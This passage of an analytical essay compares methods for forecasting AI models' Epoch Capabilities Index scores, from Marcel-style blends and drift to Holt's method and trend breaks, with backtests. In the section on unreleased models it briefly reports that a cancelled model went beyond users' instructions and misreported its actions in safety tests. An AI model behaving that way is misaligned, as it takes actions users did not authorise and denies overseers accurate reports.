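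Marcel's weight of 2 is also too large for these data, because the noise is small compared with the real differences between models. The scores of the 24 models have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Opus 4.8, from 155.63 to 159.77, corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about 1.3 if the errors are roughly normal. With these values, the formula for the best weight puts about 95% of the weight on a model's own score, compared with the 86% that Marcel puts on a full-time player's record. Even giving the group average the remaining 5% would raise the miss to 5.4.

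Shrinkage helps in two of the ten cases, the two in which the blend missed by most. For Claude Opus 4.5, the blend was only 139.48, partly because it included a model from February 2024. The 11 models released in the three months before Opus 4.5 averaged 146.09, so a pull towards them reduces the miss from 10.49 to 9.54. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ten models of the preceding three months averaged 149.75, also above the blend, and the miss falls from 8.59 to 8.11. Shrinkage helps in both cases because the group average contained newer information than the blend, and luck in the Opus scores had little to do with it. For the other eight targets, the group average was below the blend, so shrinkage makes the miss larger.

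### A later check: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after the date of Epoch AI's table. With GPT-5.6 Sol as Astra's predecessor, the blend forecasts a score of 159.12, the last-value method forecasts 161.06, and adding 56 days of drift to the last value gives 163.33. Astra scored 166 in the comparison by Lee at Epoch AI, so the forecasts were too low by 6.9, 4.9 and 2.7 respectively. As before, the forecast with drift was the most accurate, followed by the last value and then the blend.

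Part of each miss comes from a change of edition, since Lee's comparison also puts Sol higher, at 162. Starting from 162 reduces the last-value formula's miss to about 4 and the drift formula's to 1.7. The formulas still rank in the same order, because a blend of the scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol must be lower than Sol's own score.

Astra is also a more expensive product than Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on its Intelligence Index, a separate scale from the ECI. Astra costs $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends to the model, compared with $4 for Sol, and $50 per million tokens that the model produces, compared with $20. If OpenAI used the higher price to offer a larger or more costly system, some of the gain comes from Astra being a higher-end product and not only from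 eight weeks of progress.

A drift calculated from 2024 and 2025 will also be too low if progress has since sped up. METR, which measures AI capabilities, found such a change when it investigated Anthropic, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

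The released Opus models show a smaller acceleration. Their ECI rose at 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.1 and at 17.7 from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5, about 1.4 times as fast. That falls within METR's range, and thezvi acknowledges that the case for an acceleration is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Astra comes from a different developer, so the finding about Anthropic is at most a hint about why Astra scored so high. A single miss of 2 or 3 points isn't enough to show that the drift has changed, since the method's forecast for GPT-5.1 was off by more than 4 points in the opposite direction.

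### Which model succeeds which?

The two lineages mostly follow product names, but other choices would be just as defensible. Anthropic released no Opus model between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.80, was much more recent evidence of what the company could build. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 came out between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and scored higher than both. A customer who used GPT-5.5 could have moved to any of the three versions of GPT-5.6.

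The table below changes one of these choices at a time and gives the mean absolute error of each method.

| Lineage rule | Targets | 5/4/3 blend | Last value | Last value plus drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main test | 10 | 5.44 | 2.90 | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 5.06 | 2.90 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex added | 11 | 4.94 | 2.63 | 1.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 added | 11 | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.83 |
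| GPT-5.6 Luna replaces GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 5.03 | 2.90 | 1.95 |

The ranking of the three methods stays the same under every rule, but it can change completely for a single model. If Fable 5 is treated as the predecessor of Opus 5, the last-value forecast is only 0.89 too high, the blend is 2.33 too low and the drift forecast is 2.72 too high. If Luna is treated as the successor of GPT-5.5, the blend is off by only 0.39, while the drift forecast is 5.59 too high. The blend tends to forecast too low, which happens to reduce its error for Luna because Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

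The finding that all three methods' forecasts were too low for Astra also depends on which model is treated as its predecessor. GPT-5.5 Pro, an expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 161.71 in April. Someone who treated Astra as the successor to GPT-5.5 Pro based on price would have added 133 days of drift and forecast 167.11, about a point too high.

Names, prices and release order can therefore point to different predecessors, and a forecaster who waits for the scores can pick whichever lineage makes a method look good. The main test is open to this criticism, because all ten scores were public before anyone chose its lineages. The alternative rules show that the ranking doesn't depend on that choice, but the test is still a backtest rather than a forecast made in advance. The problem will recur with each release. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis'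 *GPT-6 Astra*, and the new model's predecessor could be either GPT-6 Astra or the latest version of GPT-5.6.

### How much ten misses can prove

The ten tests overlap because they reuse scores. For example, GPT-5.1's score is the result in one row of the main table and the last-value forecast in the next. If its true value were one point higher, the miss for GPT-5.1 would change from −0.37 to +0.63 and the miss for GPT-5.2 would fall from 3.68 to 2.68. The blend uses each score in up to three later forecasts. Both lineages also cover the same nine months at two competing companies, so a burst of industry-wide progress would affect most of the rows.

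The drift method beat the last-value forecast on eight of the ten targets. If the two methods were equally likely to win each test, drift would win at least eight of ten independent tests about one time in 18, and these tests are related, which makes the result weaker evidence. A stronger reason to add drift is that a forecast with no improvement will be too low on average as long as a lineage keeps improving. The right size for the drift is much less certain from these data.

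Epoch AI also revises old scores each time it refits the index, so a forecaster at the time would have had different scores from those used here. A revision changes the misses in the table if it widens or narrows the gap between two generations, but not if it moves every model by the same amount. A one-point change in a gap is large compared with a mean absolute error of 1.47.

Epoch AI has since replaced the fitting procedure behind the September table with the Bayesian one that Barry describes, so repeating the calculation on a newer edition would give somewhat different figures. Perfect scores are one source of uncertainty. They have no finite logit, so a fit on the logit scale has to clip them to slightly below 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the new index depends on how Epoch AI clips them. The models in this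 test are strong and recent, so they are the most likely to have perfect scores on older benchmarks.

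## How do gains from training differ from gradual change in a stable population?

Marcel works well for hitters because the same players return each season, their ability changes slowly, the league average barely moves, and luck is large compared with the real differences between players. It also relies on most regular players returning regardless of their results, so that few of the outcomes it predicts are missing. None of these conditions fully holds for AI models. The rise in average scores causes most of the forecast error, and it is also the easiest problem to correct.

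### What a predecessor's score measures

Last season's batting average is a noisy measurement of an ability that the hitter still has, whereas a predecessor's benchmark score measures a system that the developer may have replaced entirely. The new model may have a different network design, different training data, more computing power, or more reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The developer's staff, methods and equipment carry over, so the old score is evidence of what they could produce at the time.

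The stages of training can improve separately. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most later techniques only make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on OpenAI's text-prediction measure. GPT-4.5 has an ECI score of 137.63, while GPT-5.5 has 158.67. Reasoning at length before answering helps to explain the gap because, according to OpenAI in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, it makes a model much more capable without improving its text predictions.

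Scores can also change quickly between models built on the same pretrained network. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on the pretrained network behind DeepSeek-V3 and released it 25 days after V3. In Epoch AI's September table, V3 scores 133.12 and R1 scores 139.72. At the drift of 14.8 points a year used in the backtest, a 6.6-point gain would take more than five months. A shared name is even weaker evidence that two models will have similar scores. GPT-5.5 scores 158.67, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version that OpenAI released 12 days later, scores 143.56.

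More at-bats make a hitter's record a better guide to his next season, but testing a model on more tasks helps only up to a point. Suppose that each score contains independent noise with variance σ², and that the gain from one generation to the next varies around its average with variance q. A forecast that adds the average gain to the last score has an expected squared error of

q + 2σ²

More tasks reduce σ² but not q, because q comes from what the developer did differently this time.

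### When the average rises

In Brown's data, the players' average barely changed during the season, so shrinking an estimate towards it introduced almost no bias. For AI models, by contrast, the average ECI of the previous three months' releases rose from 146.1 just before Claude Opus 4.5 to 151.9 just before Claude Opus 5, eight months later. Shrinking a forecast towards such an average biases it towards the lower scores of earlier models.

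Twenty20 cricket, a short form of the game in which each team normally faces at most 120 balls, falls between baseball and AI. The sport stays the same and the result of any one ball is mostly luck, but scoring has risen sharply. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) uses 1,162 Indian Premier League matches from 2008 to 2026 to estimate the chance that the team batting second will pass its opponent's total. It first estimates the probability of each possible number of runs, or of a wicket (the loss of a batter), on the next ball. It then works backwards from the end of the match to find the chance of winning from every position.

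Mishra fitted the model to the seasons up to 2023, which averaged 1.344 runs a ball, and tested it on the three later seasons, which averaged 1.598. To bring the model up to date, Mishra gave recent seasons more weight, with a half-life of 0.75 seasons, so each season counts about 40% as much as the one after it. That is a much faster decline than in Marcel. But the fitted average rose only to 1.424, less than a third of the way to the new level. The remaining gap of 0.174 runs a ball comes to about 21 runs over 120 balls.

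The extra weight on recent seasons improved the predictions. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, fell from 0.1637 to 0.1489. In trials on the last three training seasons, shorter half-lives kept giving better predictions, and Mishra stopped at 0.75 only because anything shorter would have left too little usable data. Similarly, the best weights in the AI backtest put everything on the latest score.

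No choice of weights could have closed the gap, because no average can exceed the highest value that goes into it. Let the weights w₁, w₂, … be zero or more and add up to 1, and let M be the highest past value. Replacing every past value with M can only raise the average, so

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≤ w₁M + w₂M + … = M

A forecast can exceed M only with an added term or a negative weight. For example, repeating the latest gain gives x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂, which puts a weight of 2 on the latest value and −1 on the one before. Mishra calls the limit a "hard ceiling" and chose not to extrapolate the trend beyond it.

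Mishra also trained machine-learning models to predict the winner directly, but their greater flexibility didn't solve the problem. The model with the most detailed inputs fitted the old seasons best and predicted the new ones worst, because it used the target total and had learned how such totals related to winning when scoring was lower. A simple regression predicted the new seasons better than any of these models.

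### How much noise is there to remove?

Shrinkage reduces error by removing noise, so it helps little when there is little noise. For Brown's position players, the noise in a half-season average had three times the variance of ability. The best weight on a player's own record is therefore one quarter, and shrinkage cuts the expected squared error in estimating his ability by three quarters.

The ECI is much less noisy. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the ten models in the backtest are 4.2 points wide on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points if the errors are roughly normal. Noise of that size accounts for about 5% of the variance among the 24 models released shortly before Opus 5, so shrinkage can remove only about 5% of the expected squared error. That lowers the typical error from 1.27 points to 1.23.

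The noise is sizable compared with a single generation's gain, which averaged 2.8 points in the backtest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.95 points above Opus 4.6, and each model's score lies inside the other's interval. The difference is clear after two more generations. Opus 5 scored 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, and their intervals don't overlap.

A model's level is therefore fairly well known, but its latest gain often isn't. If the errors in two scores are independent, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. This figure may be too high, because successive models take many of the same tests and an unrepresentative test can shift both scores the same way. Either way, one small gain is weak evidence of a slowdown. Averaging several noisy observations, as Marcel does, makes more sense for the gains than for the scores.

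### Models that never appear

Some results are also missing in baseball, because players who have an unlucky season may lose their places. But their earlier results remain on record, whereas outsiders may never see a score for a model that its developer cancels.

Suppose the gains of a developer's new models over their predecessors are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the new models will score below their predecessors. If the developer holds those back, the average gain among the released models rises to 2.6 points. If it also holds back every model that gains more than 4 points, perhaps because it considers them unsafe, the average returns to 2 points and the standard deviation falls to 1.1.

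Someone forecasting the scores of released models doesn't have to correct for how the developer chooses which models to release, as long as that policy stays the same, because it also affected the past gains. A change of policy causes errors that can't be predicted from the earlier scores.

Google may have dropped a model because of weak results. According to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised it for June and then abandoned it. One analyst estimates that training such a model can cost as much as $400 million, so Google probably had a strong reason. It was struggling to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so disappointing performance is a plausible but unproven explanation. A list of released models omits the abandoned model and shows Google's Pro line going straight from Gemini 3.1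 Pro to Gemini 4.

OpenAI removed a strong model from the pool of new releases when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. In safety tests, however, it went beyond users' instructions and did not accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

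More such cases may follow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's summary of that reporting, *'Stop training new models'*, both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Anthropic said it might slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay future models. These accounts don't quantify the gap, but if they are right, a forecast of the best released model depends partly on what companies are willing to release.

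Developers sometimes release a model that scores lower than its predecessor. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.16, compared with 152.09 for Grok 4.20 two months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.29 below Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 also scored slightly below GPT-5. A lower price or faster responses may be good reasons to release a model that scores no higher.

### Is an age adjustment all that Marcel lacks?

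Marcel is useful for forecasting hitters even though they change too. Its age adjustment raises the forecast for a young hitter and lowers it for an older one. A steady upward trend could similarly adjust the forecasts for AI models. If so, the blend fails only because it lacks a term for that trend.

The ten targets of the backtest can test this. First, move each of the three old scores forward by 14.8 points a year, from its own release date to that of the new model. Then average them with Marcel's weights of 5, 4 and 3. For Claude Opus 5, the scores of Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 become 160.04, 159.95 and 161.84, and the forecast is

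(5 × 160.04 + 4 × 159.95 + 3 × 161.84)/12 = 160.46

The actual score was 161.59, so the error falls from 5.15 points to 1.13. The table gives the mean absolute error over all ten models at several rates of drift.

| Drift, points a year | 5/4/3 blend plus drift | Last value plus drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.44 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| 14.8 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 18.9 | 2.06 | 1.62 |

Adding a drift of 14.8 points a year cuts the blend's error by more than three quarters, to slightly below that of the last value plus drift. The difference is too small to matter, and the two methods' root mean square errors are almost the same, at 1.94 and 1.93. Still, the result supports the defence of Marcel, because most of the blend's error came from the missing trend, and the older scores no longer make the forecast worse once the drift brings them up to date.

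But the blend depends more on getting the drift right. It moves scores forward by 143 days on average, compared with 69 days for the last-value method, so an error in the drift affects it about twice as much. With a drift of 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models, the blend is again clearly worse than the last-value method.

A baseball forecaster also has much better evidence for the adjustment. Thousands of hitters have already turned 30, in different years and on different teams, and an ageing curve built from their records shows what usually happens next. An AI trend runs over calendar time, which is the same for every model. No model has been through the coming year, so the forecaster has to extend the trend beyond the last observation.

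### New training methods

The trend in AI scores can change when developers find a new way to train models, and no ageing curve contains such a change. The first reasoning models are the clearest case. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning gives a frontier score of 134.3 in mid-December 2024, with the upper end of the 90% prediction interval at about 139.2. OpenAI's o1 came out that month and scored 142.67. A forecaster who treated the old trend as an ageing curve would have been more than 8 points too low.

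A second change appeared in pretraining in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average error in predicting the next small piece of text, so lower is better. Before February 2026 it fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

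Small differences on this scale can matter a lot. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says its models developed far-reaching new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at values below 0.8. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems automating the work. Those investments began well before the models appeared, but the benchmark scores of earlier models did not reflect them.

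The evidence for this second change is weaker than for the first. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fairly small amount of held-out text from its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. The ECI also showed no comparable jump in the following months. GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which set the records from March to June 2026, scored only 0.3 to 1.6 points above Epoch AI's straight-line trend. They are this close partly because Epoch AI included their scores when it fitted the line.

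A later score fits an acceleration better. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 6 points above the same trend and close to the top of its 90% prediction interval. But that score comes from a later edition of the index and is for a different developer's model, so it can't confirm that OpenAI's pretraining gains changed the ECI trend.

The defence of Marcel therefore holds only while training methods stay the same. A trend term corrects the average error while progress is steady, but the forecaster still has to allow for a new method that changes the rate of progress.

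### Where the population view still holds

Some of the rise in scores comes from greater computing power, and models trained with the same amount of computation can look much more like a stable population. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that anyone can download. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models would not exceed. They avoided the highest score because outliers were common. They fitted this ceiling on one period's models and tested it on the next period's, using four periods up to March 2025.

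On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The ceiling kept rising on hard competition mathematics. The later periods lasted only three months each, so the test provides little evidence about stability over several years. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training method could raise the ceiling without extra computation.

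Shrinkage also helps in judging who is really in first place. The top entry in a noisy ranking usually owes its position partly to luck, and it tends to fall when measured again. The effect can be large. If a baseball position player hits .335 in the first half and the group average is .255, a weight of one quarter on his own record gives an estimate of .275. Mishra found that luck also blurs rankings in cricket. None of the 36 differences between neighbours in the study's top-ten tables of players was statistically distinguishable from zero.

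The top scores in the ECI table are also close together. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 161.06 and 162.48, and each score has a 90% interval about 6 points wide. If all four models were equally capable and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. Errors shared by the models would make this effect smaller.

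The expected drop of 1.9 points applies to a new measurement of the same model. A successor has had further training, and at 14.8 points a year, about six and a half weeks of progress would make up for that drop. Someone who expects the next model to score lower because the last one was probably lucky is treating a new model as a retest of the old one.

Developers also differ in lasting ways, both overall and on particular benchmarks. OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. The next table compares four other developers with Epoch AI's frontier trend for reasoning models, using models released about a year apart. Their distances from the trend are negative because it follows only record-setting models.

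| Developer | Model in 2025 | Distance from trend | Model in 2026 | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | −4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | −8.5 | Kimi K3 | −6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | −2.0 | Grok 4.5 | −9.2 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 | −11.2 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | −17.8 |

Anthropic and Moonshot stayed roughly as far behind the trend as before, and Mistral AI was last in both years. For these developers, the distance from the trend is more like a hitter's ability than the score is, because it doesn't rise automatically with every year of progress. A forecaster could blend several of a developer's past distances, shrink them, and add the result to the trend.

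Assuming that a developer stays the same distance from the trend can give a much better forecast than repeating its last model's score. If we assume Moonshot stayed as far behind the trend as it was with Kimi K2, the forecast for Kimi K3 is 154.9, which is 2.4 points too low. Repeating K2's score gives a forecast 16.8 points too low. But xAI lost ground relative to the trend between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, so keeping Grok 4's distance from the trend gives a forecast for Grok 4.5 that is about 7 points too high. Repeating Grok 4's score gives one that is 7 points too low.

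## How should the gain between generations be projected?

Every forecast in the backtest that beat the last value did so by adding 14.8 ECI points a year, a rate estimated from just two models, o1-mini and GPT-5. Other ways to estimate a rate of progress and carry it forward differ mainly in how much of the past they use and in what they assume after a model scores better or worse than expected.

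### Drift per year or per release?

The simplest method is

forecast = last score + r × elapsed time

where r is the drift:

r = (newest score − oldest score)/(time between them)

The rate depends only on the first and last scores because the scores in between cancel out, so noise in either one directly affects it. The method also assumes that developers keep everything they gained with their latest model. If that model scored two points more than expected, the forecasts for its successors rise by two points.

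Measuring drift per release gives poor forecasts when the time between releases changes. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.6, the Opus models gained 28.47 points in four releases, or 7.1 per release. Adding 7.1 to the score of Opus 4.6 gives a forecast of 162.1 for Opus 4.7, which scored 155.93. But the first of the four gains took almost 15 months, while Opus 4.7 came out only 70 days after Opus 4.6. The 28.47 points took 707 days, a rate of 14.7 points a year. Using that rate lowers the forecast to 157.8 and reduces the error from 6.2 points to 1.9.

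When releases are close together and fairly evenly spaced, elapsed time matters much less. In the ten backtest forecasts, the gaps ranged from 28 to 111 days, and their correlation with the gains was 0.05. GPT-5.2 gained 3.68 points in 28 days, while GPT-5.1 lost 0.37 in 98. Adding the average gain of 2.82 points to every predecessor's score would have given a mean absolute error of 1.43, about the same as the 1.47 for drift by time. But nobody knew that average beforehand, and it would stop working if developers changed how often they release models.

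Counting releases can also distort a comparison between periods, because a period with more frequent releases could look like one with faster progress. To avoid this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a version of the data with one value for every day, interpolated linearly between record scores.

### A straight line through the records

A fitted line uses all the record-setting models instead of two:

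score = a + b × time

A least-squares fit to the six models that set ECI records from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 gives the line a slope b of 14.0 points a year.

Seven more models set records over the next ten months. The line's predictions for them have a mean absolute error of 0.96 points. For the last of them, Claude Fable 5, the prediction is 162.0 and the actual score is 162.48. Extending the two-model rate of 14.8 from GPT-5 works about as well, with a mean absolute error of 0.83 points. Both calculations use the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

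The two methods give different forecasts after an unexpected score. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch AI's frontier line, fitted to records up to June, was at 168.2 on that date, but Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174, though in a later edition of the index. Taken literally, the line predicts a frontier below the existing record and doesn't reach 174 until April 2027. Adding drift to the latest record gives a frontier of about 180 by April.

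The line assumes that Fable 5.2's lead is temporary, while the drift method assumes it is permanent. Refitting the line with the new record would raise it only part of the way to that record. The record is a better starting point for forecasting the frontier a few months ahead, because it can't fall within one edition.

### Holt's method and the damped trend

Charles Holt published a method in 1957 that falls between these two. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and another of the growth rate, and updates both after each new score. With Δt for the time since the previous model, the steps are

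new level = α × new score + (1 − α) × (old level + old rate × Δt)

new rate = β × (new level − old level)/Δt + (1 − β) × old rate

forecast = new level + new rate × time to the next model

The forecaster chooses α and β between 0 and 1. A higher α gives more weight to the newest score, and a higher β gives more weight to the newest gain. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method is the same as adding a fixed drift to the last value.

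With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, suppose the level at Claude Opus 4.5 is 149.97 and the rate is 14.8 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later and scored 154.98, against a forecast of 152.93. The new level is 0.8 × 154.98 + 0.2 × 152.93 = 154.57. The level rose 4.60 points in 73 days, or 23.0 a year, so the new rate is 0.2 × 23.0 + 0.8 × 14.8, about 16.5. The forecast for Opus 4.7 is then 157.73, which is 1.80 too high. Repeating these updates gives misses of −0.28 for Opus 4.8 and +1.53 for Opus 5. Fixed drift missed the same three models by −1.89, +0.09 and +1.55.

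Holt's method therefore does not improve the forecasts here, and it can make them worse. With β = 1, the rate after Opus 4.6 would have been the full 23.0, and the forecast for Opus 4.7 would have been 3.1 points too high. A single gain is a poor measure of the growth rate because successive models come out so close together.

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie added damping in 1985, for series whose growth is likely to slow. Each period's expected gain is φ times the one before, where φ is a number below 1:

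forecast = level + rate × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here h is the number of periods ahead. Suppose the rate is 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, and φ is 0.95 a month. Over two months the expected gain is 2.2 points, compared with 2.3 without damping, so damping hardly matters for a model due soon. Over a year the expected gain is 10.2 points instead of 14, and it never exceeds 22.2 at any horizon.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about the length of task that AI models can complete, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The gains from shifting money into a new kind of training would then run out. This argument supports damping towards a slower rate, rather than towards zero as in the formula above.

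The ECI showed no such slowdown up to mid-2026. A forecast that starts from GPT-5 and assumes a gain of 14 points a year, damped with φ = 0.95, gives 158.9 for Claude Fable 5 ten months later, which is 3.6 points too low. Without damping, the forecast is less than one point too low. A forecaster may still have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they have to come from evidence other than the scores.

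### Shrinking the growth rate

Shrinking the forecast for Claude Opus 5 towards other models' average score made it worse, because that average was lower than the score of any recent Opus model. Growth rates don't have this problem. They do not automatically rise from year to year, so other developers' rates are a reasonable guide to one developer's future rate. Statisticians call this partial pooling:

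pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × field rate

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Opus models gained 11.96 points in 259 days, or 16.9 a year. The field rate is the backtest's 14.8. With an illustrative weight of one half, the pooled rate is 15.8. Opus 5 came out 169 days after Opus 4.6, so the projection is

154.98 + 15.8 × 169/365 ≈ 162.3

The actual score was 161.6. The field rate alone does slightly better, at 161.8, and Anthropic's own rate alone gives 162.8.

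The formula for the best weight has the same form as in baseball:

w = τ²/(τ² + v)

Now τ² is the variance of developers' true growth rates, and v is the noise variance of this developer's measured rate. If each score has noise variance σ² and the record covers T years, then v = 2σ²/T², so doubling the record cuts v to a quarter. Epoch AI's intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 give a v of about 4.3, so the measured rate of 16.9 points a year is uncertain by about 2 points a year in either direction. If real progress comes in bursts, the uncertainty is greater.

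To estimate τ², a forecaster needs the rates of several developers. These five were all available by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6:

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | 14.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5.2 | 9.5 |
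| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.8 |

The variance of the five rates is 13.1. Noise in the scores accounts for about 6.0 of that, which leaves 7.1 for τ². Anthropic's weight is then 7.1/(7.1 + 4.3), or about 0.6, close to the illustrative value of one half. But five rates are very few for estimating a variance. If all five developers were improving at the same rate, the right weight would be zero, yet noise alone would still produce a spread this wide about one time in 15.

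The choice of weight hardly matters for Opus 5, because any weight from 0 to 1 gives a projection between 161.8 and 162.8. Pooling helps more when the developer's record is short. For example, Opus 4.6 gained 5.01 points on Opus 4.5 in 73 days, a rate of 25 points a year. Noise in a rate measured over so short a time has a standard deviation of almost 9 points a year, so the formula gives the rate a weight of only 0.09. Projecting Opus 4.7 at 25 points a year gives 159.8, which is 3.9 points too high. The pooled rate of 15.7 points a year gives a forecast that is 2.1 points too high.

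### What a break in the trend does

Everything so far assumes that the growth rate stays the same or changes gradually. A line with a break has one slope before a certain date s and another after it:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − s)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. This line bends but doesn't jump. To allow for a jump as well, the forecaster can fit two separate lines.

Epoch AI fits two lines to the ECI. The first covers record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The second covers the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first.

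A forecaster who missed the break would have projected GPT-5's score 13.2 points too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and adding 6 points a year gives 136.8 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.0.

This seems to contradict Ho and colleagues, who found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low. Part of the explanation is that the two fits cover different models and dates. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by 0.352 per year until a break in April 2024 and by 0.689 per year afterwards. One unit on their scale equals about 23.8 ECI points, because the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 0.84 on their scale and 20 on Epoch AI's. Their slope before the break is therefore about 8.4 ECI points per year, not 6.

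Ho and colleagues' fit, with its slope of 8.4, must include weaker models from before GPT-4, which make the line steeper. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.67 almost a year later. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning starts at GPT-4 and leaves out the reasoning models released up to February 2025.

The table gives five projected scores for GPT-5's release date. The first two come from least-squares lines through the records available to a forecaster on 1 September 2024, using scores from the September 2026 table. The other three start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and apply a published rate of gain.

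| Method | Points a year | Projection | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 131.3 | +18.7 |
| The same line with LLaMA-65B added | 9.3 | 140.3 | +9.7 |
| Epoch AI's rate without reasoning | 6 | 136.8 | +13.2 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate before April 2024 | 8.4 | 139.5 | +10.5 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate for the whole period | 13.1 | 144.8 | +5.2 |

LLaMA-65B, a Meta model, came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 109.71. Including this one model makes the slope four times as steep and halves the error. The table also shows that the 136.8 projection benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI's rate of 6 draws on models released after September 2024, while the records available at the time gave a rate of 2.3.

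The different windows don't fully explain why the two accounts disagree. Even at 8.4 points a year, the projection is 10.5 points too low for GPT-5. A line fitted up to September 2024 might be somewhat steeper, because it would include the first months after the April break, but it would have to rise by almost 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach 150. So "slightly" understates the miss at the end of that year, unless the line was much steeper than the slopes Ho and colleagues report.

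### Finding a break in time

To test whether allowing for a break improves predictions, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a single line, a line with a break, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and several curves that accelerate. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

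The separate lines did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line did best on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and no outside tools, which may be why the newer training methods helped less there. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models.

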